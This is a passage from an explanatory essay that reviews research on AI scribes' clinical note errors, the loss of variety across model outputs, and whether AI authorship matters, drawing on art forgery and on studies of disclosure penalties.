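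The reviewers found invented content in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the human-written ones, yet they preferred Suki's notes more often (47% to 39%), so a preference test alone would have ranked the less accurate notes higher.

The preferences may depend heavily on who wrote the human notes, because only one doctor wrote them in each specialty. In obstetrics and gynaecology, one reviewer preferred the human note 88% of the time, while a reviewer in cardiology preferred Suki's 70% of the time. Palm and colleagues accept that this may reflect how well those doctors write.

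*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian outpatient trial in which an AI scribe ran silently during appointments while clinicians wrote their notes as usual. Across 18 pairs of notes, the AI's averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI notes were slightly less accurate, at 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5, a total difference of three points over the 18 notes.

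One senior clinician on the project team scored all the notes, and Memon and colleagues don't describe any blinding. The clinician checked the notes against the AI scribe's own transcript. If the scribe had misheard 15 milligrams as 50, the AI's note would have matched the transcript, and the doctor's correct note would have looked wrong.

The table shows the average AI score minus the average human score on four items, each with a maximum of 5.

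| Item | Veterans study | Palm and colleagues | Memon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | −1.23 | +0.43 | +0.61 |
| Organised | −1.06 | +0.18 | +0.78 |
| Useful | −1.03 | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Accurate | AI lower | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The human notes were more accurate in all three studies, although the difference was small in two of them. The studies disagree about thoroughness, perhaps because their recordings and human notes differed. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings with very poor sound, while the veterans study deliberately included noise and masks. In the Australian trial, the human notes came from working clinics, where one doctor admitted to writing "very minimalist" letters because longer ones took too much time, so an AI scribe could easily be more thorough.

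Simulated visits may also be harder than ordinary ones. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* used deliberately difficult scenarios and reports lower scores than studies of AI scribes in real clinics. Results also vary by patient group. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults, but worse for children.

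### Which errors scribes make, and how serious they are

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts for four kinds of error and rated the harm that each could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

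| Error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Two-thirds of the drafts had no errors that concerned the physicians. Many of the errors were minor, such as an irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer. But 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction the physician had not given, to take aspirin for ankle pain. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 260 to 620 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious.

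The true number could be higher, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They did have an advantage over other readers, because they were reviewing their own visits, usually on the same day, and had been asked to look for errors. The pilot included no notes written without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have made fewer serious errors writing the notes themselves.

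Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into a quality score with a maximum of 4. For each kind of error, a note loses 0.2 points per level of severity, so a note whose only error is an omission rated 5 still scores 3. Only 11 of the 356 drafts scored below 3, fewer than the 19 with an error rated 4 or 5.

Omissions are more common than inventions but less often very serious. Draper and colleagues gave seven scribes the same eight recorded consultations, in which actors played both doctor and patient. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors and inventions 7.8%. Doctors rated 18.8% of the inventions as very serious, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. Because omissions were so common, they still accounted for 60% of the very serious errors.

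Fox and colleagues searched for errors more intensively. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, then two models tried to refute the more important ones and a third settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. Some errors were invented identities and dates, and the scribes had no access to the patient records that would have supplied names and dates. Excluding these errors lowers the figure to 24.8%.

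The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies. The knee patient's note had a similar fault. Another scribe made the opposite mistake. A chest pain patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

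The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 of the possible errors again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It accepted 79.0%, compared with 9.3% when it was told to refute them. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who checked samples by hand upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine, so their standard was closer to the lenient instruction.

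Human notes also do poorly when checked strictly against the visit. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the visits. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Some discrepancies were omissions of facts that a concise note could reasonably leave out. An error rate for AI notes is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked human notes in the same way.

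### When researchers plant the errors

How much clinicians edit a draft is weak evidence of whether they catch its errors. In the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians typically changed 9% of the words and left about one note in seven untouched. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats these figures as a sign that doctors stop checking once a scribe is usually right. That may happen, but two-thirds of the evaluated drafts had no errors, so a careful reader could also leave many unchanged. Changing a single word may also be enough to correct a dose.

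Biro and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2025 simulation by planting known errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 messages with draft replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed any given one, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

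This is much better evidence about oversight than the 60% accuracy in Rouhizadeh and colleagues' test. It supports their worry that clinicians let AI errors through, but for a different reason. The physicians' answers about the drafts suggest they knew that AI had written them. If so, they didn't miss the errors because they failed to recognise the author, and they would have learned nothing new from a detector.

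The study had only 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, and harder or easier errors could have changed the result considerably. It also had no drafts by human colleagues, and the physicians might have missed just as many errors in those. The drafts were replies to messages rather than visit notes, and a doctor who has just seen the knee patient may remember the penicillin, which a doctor in a simulation has no visit to remember it from. Multiplying the two-thirds by Taylor and colleagues' 5.3% therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many signed notes contain a serious error, also because the 5.3% counts only errors that physicians had already noticed.

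How clinicians edit AI drafts may affect how many errors remain. In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly and changed others by giving the AI instructions. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. The doctors also showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

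Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher, argues in Federal Practitioner that omissions are especially hard to catch because the rest of the note still reads well. But Fox and colleagues' companion study reports that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors. That comparison rests on only four faulty drafts, so it can't settle the question.

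AI models that check notes are clearly weak at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and had eight versions of an AI checker score them against the transcript. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or a change, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. For the knee patient, the list would include that penicillin causes hives, and the checker would look for that fact instead of checking in general whether anything was missing. The better of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

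## What is missed when pieces are judged one at a time?

A human-or-AI test usually misses homogenization, a loss of variety across many pieces, because judges assess each piece separately. Each short story may be acceptable alone, but a judge who reads only one can't tell whether the next hundred by the same author will be much the same. This matters to anyone who uses a model repeatedly, such as a magazine that prints an AI story every week.

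*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) uses a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The researchers gave GPT-4 the beginning of the story and had it write 100 continuations. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Any one of these continuations would seem reasonable to someone who read only that one.

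### Twenty story endings

Suppose human writers use 20 story endings equally often, and an AI always uses the same one of the 20. The stories are otherwise alike. A reader who sees one story and doesn't know the AI's habit can only guess who wrote it, because people use that ending too.

Now suppose the reader sees two stories, either both by the AI or both by people (two different writers), and answers "AI" whenever the endings match. The AI's endings always match, so the reader is right on every AI pair. Two human stories have the same ending one time in 20, so the reader is right on 95% of the human pairs. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the reader is right 97.5% of the time.

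A reader who already knows the AI's usual ending can judge from one story. If this reader labels every story with that ending AI and the rest human, they will be right about all the AI stories and 95% of the human ones. Their accuracy is again 97.5% on average, the highest that anyone judging single stories could reach.

Weaker habits take more stories to detect. If the AI uses its favourite ending half the time and the other 19 equally often, the matching rule gives the right answer for only 61% of pairs. With sets of ten stories, a reader who answers "AI" when at least four of them have the same ending is correct about 90% of the time.

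The example compares one AI with many human writers. A novelist who ends every book with a wedding would also fail the matching rule. An evaluator should therefore choose a human baseline that suits the use. If the AI will replace one columnist, the evaluator should compare its columns with that columnist's. If a million students will use it for their essays, the evaluator can fairly compare its essays with those of many students.

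### Looking for duplicates

Researchers who build image generators had this problem before chatbots were common. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one program generates images while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's results. These generators often produced realistic images with little variety, a fault known as mode collapse. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, and proved that this penalises generators that lack variety. In a test on artificial data with 25 clusters, a generator trained with pairs of samples reproduced all 25.

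In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) estimated how many different images a generator can make. They used the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although a year has 365 days. In general, if a batch of s items often contains a duplicate, the source probably has no more than about s² different items. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch of generated faces, and the researchers checked those pairs for near-duplicates.

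For two of the generators, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing duplicates. This suggests that each could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, compared with the roughly 200,000 photographs it was trained on. The duplicates did not closely resemble any of those photographs, so the generators weren't simply copying. The estimate assumes that no face is far more common than the rest. If a generator produced one particular face 10% of the time, a batch of 20 would probably contain duplicates even if its other faces never repeated.

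### How HUSE finds a lack of variety

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduces HUSE, a measure that can detect missing variety even though people still rate one sentence at a time. It estimates how often the best possible judge would be wrong about whether a person or a machine wrote a sentence.

That judge needs only two numbers for each sentence: how likely people are to write it, and how likely the model is. The judge answers "AI" whenever the model's number is larger. Human readers have a fair sense of what people write but don't know what the model can't or won't write, so HUSE gets that information from the model. It works as follows:

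1. The researchers collect 100 sentences by people and 100 by the model, written in response to the same kinds of input.
2. They calculate the probability that the model would produce each of the 200 sentences, including the human ones, and adjust it for length.
3. Twenty online workers rate how typical each sentence is. The average rating stands in for the human probability, which nobody can calculate. For comments on Reddit, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with how often the sentences really occurred.
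4. Each sentence becomes a point on a graph, with its rating on one axis and the model's probability on the other. A simple program guesses who wrote each sentence from the authors of the 16 nearest points. HUSE is twice the program's error rate.

A HUSE of 1 means that the program does no better than chance, and 0 means that it is never wrong. The researchers then repeat the last step with the ratings alone, which gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further drop in the error rate when the model's probabilities are added must come from a lack of variety, so the variety score is:

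HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

In the example with 20 endings, readers would find all the endings equally typical, so HUSE-Q would be 1. Adding the model's probabilities would cut the error rate to 2.5%, so HUSE and HUSE-D would both be 0.05.

Hashimoto and colleagues applied the method to systems that wrote headlines for news stories and replies to online comments. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The lower the temperature, the less often it picks them.

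| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (variety) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look much better to people and harder for them to recognise as machine-written. With only the ratings, the program was wrong about 46% of the time, close to guessing. But the change also made the headlines easier to recognise for a judge that had the model's probabilities as well as the ratings. With both, the program was wrong only 13% of the time.

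One story reported that the Buffalo Bills football team had fired its president. People rated the model's plain headline and the human one, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", as equally typical. But the model was extremely unlikely to write anything like the human headline, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's managers.

Like a detector's failure, a high HUSE doesn't prove that AI and human work are the same, because the ratings only estimate how likely people are to write each sentence. The method also requires the model's probabilities for sentences that people wrote, which companies often don't provide for their chatbots. Most later studies therefore compare the outputs with one another.

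### Do AI stories resemble each other more than human stories do?

Xu, Jojic and colleagues turned their Kafka example into a measurement. They cut a story into short segments and, after each one, had a model write 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checked whether those continuations included events similar to the next ones in the story. Events that kept recurring in the continuations got a low score for uniqueness, especially if they appeared when the model had seen only the start of the story.

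Human stories scored well above those by GPT-4 and Llama 3 on writing prompts from Reddit and summaries of television episodes. Using different models would not have raised the scores much, because Llama 3's stories scored nearly as low when compared with GPT-4's continuations as with Llama 3's own.

The score is biased, however, because every comparison is with AI continuations. A twist that half of all amateur writers use would still count as unique if GPT-4 rarely produced it. High scores for human stories therefore show that they differ from AI stories, but not that they differ from one another.

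*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) also compared human stories with each other. The researchers collected short human stories for 44 Reddit prompts and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write stories from the same prompts. A judge read one story and then chose which of two others had the more similar plot. People judged 100 of these sets of three stories, and an automatic method that agreed with them 82% of the time then judged 53,240 sets.

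When one of the two candidates was by the same model as the first story, the automatic method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the first story and one candidate were by people, it chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. So a person's story was typically more like an AI's story than like another person's. This can happen if AI stories lie near the middle of the range of human ones, just as most residents of a town live closer to the town hall than to a randomly chosen resident. A story near the middle may also pass easily as human, since it contains little to surprise a reader.

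The human stories all had at least 100 upvotes on Reddit, and voters may favour unusual plots. The gap might be smaller with a more ordinary selection.

Other kinds of writing show similar differences. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that, in a study of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) examined maths questions and feedback on essays. The models' output was 78% more similar to one another in wording than human writing was, and 51% more similar in meaning. It also covered a narrower range of teaching approaches, which a teacher checking one maths question at a time would probably not notice.

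### When people borrow ideas from AI

Stories that people write themselves can also become more alike if the writers get their ideas from the same model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

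The raters found stories by writers who could get one AI idea 5.4% more novel than stories by people who worked alone. When writers could get five ideas, their stories were rated 8.1% more novel than those by people who worked alone. The writers who scored as least creative on a word-association test gained the most.

But the AI-assisted stories were less varied as a group. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story was 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories when its writer could get one AI idea, and 0.72 points closer with up to five. These shifts are small, equal to 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among people who worked alone.

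The raters were right about novelty, because an idea can be new to someone who reads six stories even if it is familiar to someone who reads 300. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer benefits from using AI while readers as a group get a narrower choice.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its missing baseline

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that different models give similar answers. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity to each other above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both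 wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but add that this isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Their typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Two metaphors about time will score fairly high even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief.

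Some of the effect remains after this correction. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither team knows how often people would do so if given the same request. If 80% of them would, the models are no more repetitive than people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human answers but dropped it because they suspected most participants had used AI.

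Studies of other tasks do have human baselines, and people's responses are usually more varied than models'. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models. According to the summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used the most varied vocabulary on two of three tasks, but Google's Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature used a more varied vocabulary than people on the third.

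Whether AI answers seem more alike than human ones can also depend on what researchers count. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The AI answers were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. But the human answers concentrated on fewer themes, and people asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as the AI did. The typical AI answer mentioned four themes, while the typical human answer mentioned only one, which may partly explain why the AI answers overlapped so much.

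### Can users or developers restore variety?

Raising the temperature often does little to make a model's output more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried it on three versions of a small model called OLMo, and it had a considerable effect only on the version that had not yet been trained on human preferences. Telling models to make each story as different as possible from all the earlier ones didn't help much either.

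Better instructions can change the wording more than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the answers more than tripled, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues likewise found that prompts designed to increase variety mostly changed surface features of teaching materials.

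Giving the model a different starting point for each text seems to make its writing more varied. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) used prompts that each included a different author's biography. For fiction in the style of prize nominees, the average similarity between texts fell from 0.682 with basic prompts to 0.580. Within each genre, the AI texts were on average more varied than the human ones. Texts from the same biography had a similarity of 0.71, so the biographies accounted for much of the variety.

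A user can also ask for many answers at once. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the first ten items on GPT-4o's list covered 48% of the possible answers to simple questions, and the first hundred covered 93%. The paper also found that no single model gives the most varied answers to every question, and it proposes choosing a model for each question. Simply combining models may add less variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompting made individual design ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

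Selecting for uniqueness is possible but takes a lot of computation. Xu, Jojic and colleagues built one story piece by piece, each time keeping the most unusual of 100 candidates. The result was clearly more unusual than GPT-4's ordinary story from the same prompt, but took 2,000 times as many calls to the model. It seemed as unusual as the human story when the researchers compared it with 20 alternative continuations at each point, but not when they used 100.

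Homogenization is common in current models but not inevitable, and developers have more options for reducing it because they can change the model itself. One cause is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer conventional ones, even among equally correct answers, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains. But the same paper found that some models are more varied than the material they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) recovered variety, with little loss of accuracy, by restoring parts of a model to their state before this later training.

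### When sameness does harm

Readers lose something when stories repeat each other, but the loss can be much larger when research ideas do. Suppose 100 laboratories each pursue an idea with a 1% chance of leading to a new drug. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the laboratories got the same idea from a model, the chance is about 1%. A reviewer who read only one proposal would find it equally promising in both cases.

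The same thing can happen when one person asks a model to try a hard problem many times. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated attempts follow the same few paths, so rarer but better solutions are harder to find.

When many programs contain the same code, they can all share the same flaw, and *We're Different, We're the Same* warns that this could lead to widespread security vulnerabilities. Suppose that 1,000 companies each need a login page, and any page has a 2% chance of a serious flaw. If 1,000 programmers work independently, about 20 pages will be flawed, probably in different ways. If one model writes the same page for everyone, there is a 98% chance that no page is flawed and a 2% chance that all of them are. If they all are, an attacker who finds the flaw once can use it against every company. Inspecting a single page would not reveal this difference, because the chance that it is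 flawed is 2% in both cases.

For other work, people want consistency. If every clinic note lists allergies under the same heading, a doctor can find them quickly and will notice when the entry is missing. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only one good output, and a low variety score is not a fault in those cases.

Even so, notes about different patients should differ where the patients do. Suppose about ten in 100 patients at a clinic have a drug allergy, but an AI scribe writes "no drug allergies" in 99 of 100 notes. Each note looks normal, including the one for the knee patient who reacted to penicillin. Anyone who counted the allergies across the notes would know the scribe was missing some.

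## Does it matter who made a piece if nobody can tell?

Counting the allergies in an AI scribe's notes requires knowing which notes the scribe wrote. If nobody can tell by reading them, there has to be a record. Authorship therefore matters at least for tracing faults. Philosophers have also asked whether it affects the value of the work, mostly by discussing forged paintings.

### The debate about forged paintings

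The usual example is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who forged more than a dozen old masters after critics had dismissed his own work. In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton recalls that a leading expert in 1937 called one of the forgeries "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". Another reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and after the war the Dutch authorities tried van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He defended himself by confessing that he had painted it, but some critics refused to believe him.

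Van Meegeren's paintings looked the same after he confessed to forging them, and Lessing (1965), in *What is wrong with a forgery?*, concludes that their aesthetic value was also unchanged. The forger's fault, in his view, is a lack of originality, since Vermeer worked out a way of painting and van Meegeren imitated it almost three centuries later. As Negrich (2011) notes in *Philosophy of Art Forgeries*, Lessing can therefore deny that van Meegeren was Vermeer's equal as an artist without finding anything wrong with the pictures. The writer Arthur Koestler thought that anyone who pays a fortune for an original but wouldn't want a copy they can't tell from it is confused or a snob.

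Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that a difference nobody can see today may already matter aesthetically. Suppose you can't tell a Rembrandt from a copy, but a laboratory has told you which is which. You now have evidence that you may be able to learn to see a difference between them. That gives you a reason to treat today's looking as practice, and so to look at the two pictures differently from now on.

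Van Meegeren's career supports Goodman. Dutton explains that the first false Vermeer was plausible, though the faces were already in van Meegeren's own style. Once experts had accepted it, they compared new discoveries with it as well as with real Vermeers, so they accepted later forgeries that resembled Vermeer less and less. Dutton finds it hard to see how some of the last ones fooled anybody. Sherri Irvin argues in *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* that undetected forgeries do more harm than people had recognised, because they also distort our understanding of the genuine works we group with them. Unlabelled AI code in a "human" dataset likewise distorts the understanding of anyone who uses the dataset to learn what human code looks like.

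Goodman's argument shows that there may be a difference to find, but not that the difference matters or that the forgery is the worse picture. It also requires two objects that differ. Goodman held that nobody can forge a known poem by copying it out, since an accurate copy is just another copy of the poem.

Dutton argues that we judge a work of art partly as an achievement. In his example, a listener called Smith admires a dazzling recording of Liszt's piano studies until a friend tells him that the pianist played slowly and engineers sped up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm disappears, although the sound hasn't changed. Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring how fast he believed the pianist had played. Smith may come to admire the engineers instead, but for a different skill.

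On this view, exactly who made a piece often matters little. Dutton says that some decent stanzas by Keats would need no great reappraisal if Shelley turned out to have written them. But a musician who promises an improvisation and then plays a prepared piece misleads the audience, even though every note is the musician's own.

Lessing could accept all this and reply that achievement affects how we rate the artist, not how good the picture is. Dutton answers that hardly anyone experiences art as pure shapes or sounds, without any idea of what someone was trying to do. They disagree partly about whether "aesthetic" value includes achievement, which no experiment can settle.

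### What carries over to AI work

Goodman's point applies to AI. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study had learned to see differences that other readers missed. A doctor who knows that an AI scribe drafted a note also knows what to look for, such as a missing allergy. But some differences people could learn to see, such as denser punctuation, don't affect quality.

Dutton's argument applies where people value a piece partly as something a person did. A student's essay is supposed to show what the student can do, so an AI essay under the student's name misrepresents the achievement in the way he describes. Users of a company's login page, by contrast, want it to be secure and to let them in, and they don't care how hard it was to write.

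People may admire AI work less even when it is honestly labeled and so isn't a forgery. Dutton reports the philosopher Kendall Walton's comment that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because it would be too easy. Similarly, a picture that someone requested in one sentence may be beautiful without being much of an achievement for that person, although building the image generator was an achievement.

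Lessing's position best fits work that readers use and can check fully. Two programs that match character for character will run identically, whoever wrote them. Even then, a company using them may want to know whether it has the right to use them, and it can't determine that from the code.

### What readers think of the sender

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) measured how much being told who wrote a message changes people's opinion of its sender. The researchers asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had drafted all four, but the researchers told readers different things about who wrote them. Readers then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. In the table, 0 is roughly the average rating.

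| What readers learned about the message | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI wrote it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between the first and last groups is 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large. Readers who weren't told who wrote the message rated Alex about as highly as those who believed Alex had written it, so they probably didn't consider that AI might have written it.

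The third group's rating gives a rough estimate of how much those readers suspected AI. If they averaged the ratings they would have given in the two certain cases, weighted by how likely they thought each was, the probability they gave to AI is:

p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, partly because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that is the share of people who had done so at least once, not the share of messages. Participants had done it on about two days out of 14 on average, and some had only edited their own words. One in five may be a reasonable guess, or even a high one, for the chance that AI wrote a message entirely. Readers may also have given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since wrongly accusing a friend of sending an AI-written thank-you could hurt the friendship.

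The study, published in 2026, included two experiments and more than 1,300 participants. Molnar says in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* that frequent AI users penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than other people did. But when nobody mentioned AI, frequent users were no more suspicious than people who never used it. People who use AI therefore keep the credit for a thoughtful message only if they hide that they used it.

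### Is the penalty a bias?

Whether readers are being unfair to Alex depends on what they are rating. Zhu and Molnar draw on signalling theory, which holds that a message is better evidence about its sender when it takes more effort to produce. A careful thank-you note is evidence that a friend spent time thinking about you. If readers learn that AI wrote the whole note, they lose that evidence, so it is sensible for them to give the sender a lower rating for diligence or thoughtfulness.

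The size of the penalty is harder to justify. Readers who discount the message as evidence should move back towards the opinion of Alex they would have had without it. Some readers went further and called Alex lazy and insincere. They may have treated the choice to use AI as evidence of bad character, or they may dislike AI. No group rated Alex without seeing a message, so the experiment can't separate lost credit from added blame.

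*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a way to distinguish dislike of AI from a response to what a message reveals about its sender. Participants read messages in which the sender thanked, apologised, bragged or blamed, some labelled as partly written with AI's help. Simple dislike of AI should make the sender seem colder in every case. But if people treat a labelled message as weaker evidence about the sender, they should give less credit for thanks and apologies without thinking worse of a braggart. The researchers predicted the second pattern, and conclude that people see labelled messages as less informative about the sender's moral character.

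Readers may rate a story lower when they believe AI wrote it, even though they can judge the sentences for themselves. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the same opening. Half believed Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. The group told that ChatGPT wrote it rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, and found it more predictable and less atmospheric. The *Bot or not* experiments found a similar effect.

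Goodman's argument can't justify this penalty, since the two groups read identical words and no amount of practice would reveal a difference. The penalty looks more like a bias, though the label may also have changed how people read. Readers who believed ChatGPT had written the story were less likely to remember who had said a certain line, and more likely to expect the main character, a professor struggling with his novel, to use AI himself.

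Abel and Johnson then stopped the story halfway and asked what readers would give up to see the ending. Readers could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of work copying text. They had a reason to answer honestly, because a random draw set the amount required, and those who had offered at least that much had to give it up. The two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about as much when the story was labelled as ChatGPT's as when it was labelled as human-written.

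This evidence that people don't act on their ratings is weaker than it seems. Among all readers, those who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the rating would therefore predict a drop of only about 1.3 cents in the offer, which is too small for the study to rule out. Unlike someone choosing a book in a shop, participants had also already read half the story, and may have wanted to know how it ended whoever wrote it.

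*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that the penalty for disclosing AI use in creative writing persisted across several kinds of text and despite attempts to reduce it. It also applied when AI had only helped a human author. Readers' belief that the labelled writing was less authentic accounted for the effect. If "authentic" means that the writer lived through what they describe, then readers have a point, at least about a memoir.

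A label is most useful when it helps readers judge the risk of faults they can't see. In the earlier example, 2% of doctors' notes and 8% of AI notes contain a serious error. If half the notes are AI-made, an unlabelled note has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. That chance becomes 8% if the reader learns that AI wrote the note, or 2% if a doctor did. A clinician with limited time would be right to check the AI notes first, even if they read perfectly well. If the AI made fewer errors than doctors, it would be better to check the doctors' notes first.

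People also object to being deceived, whether or not they think the work is worse. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (Collins, 2026) contrasts learning that a band you follow is a machine with hearing a few seconds of AI music at the start of a podcast. The podcast's listeners never believed they knew the musicians, so they have little reason to feel cheated.

### Who answers for a change to the code?

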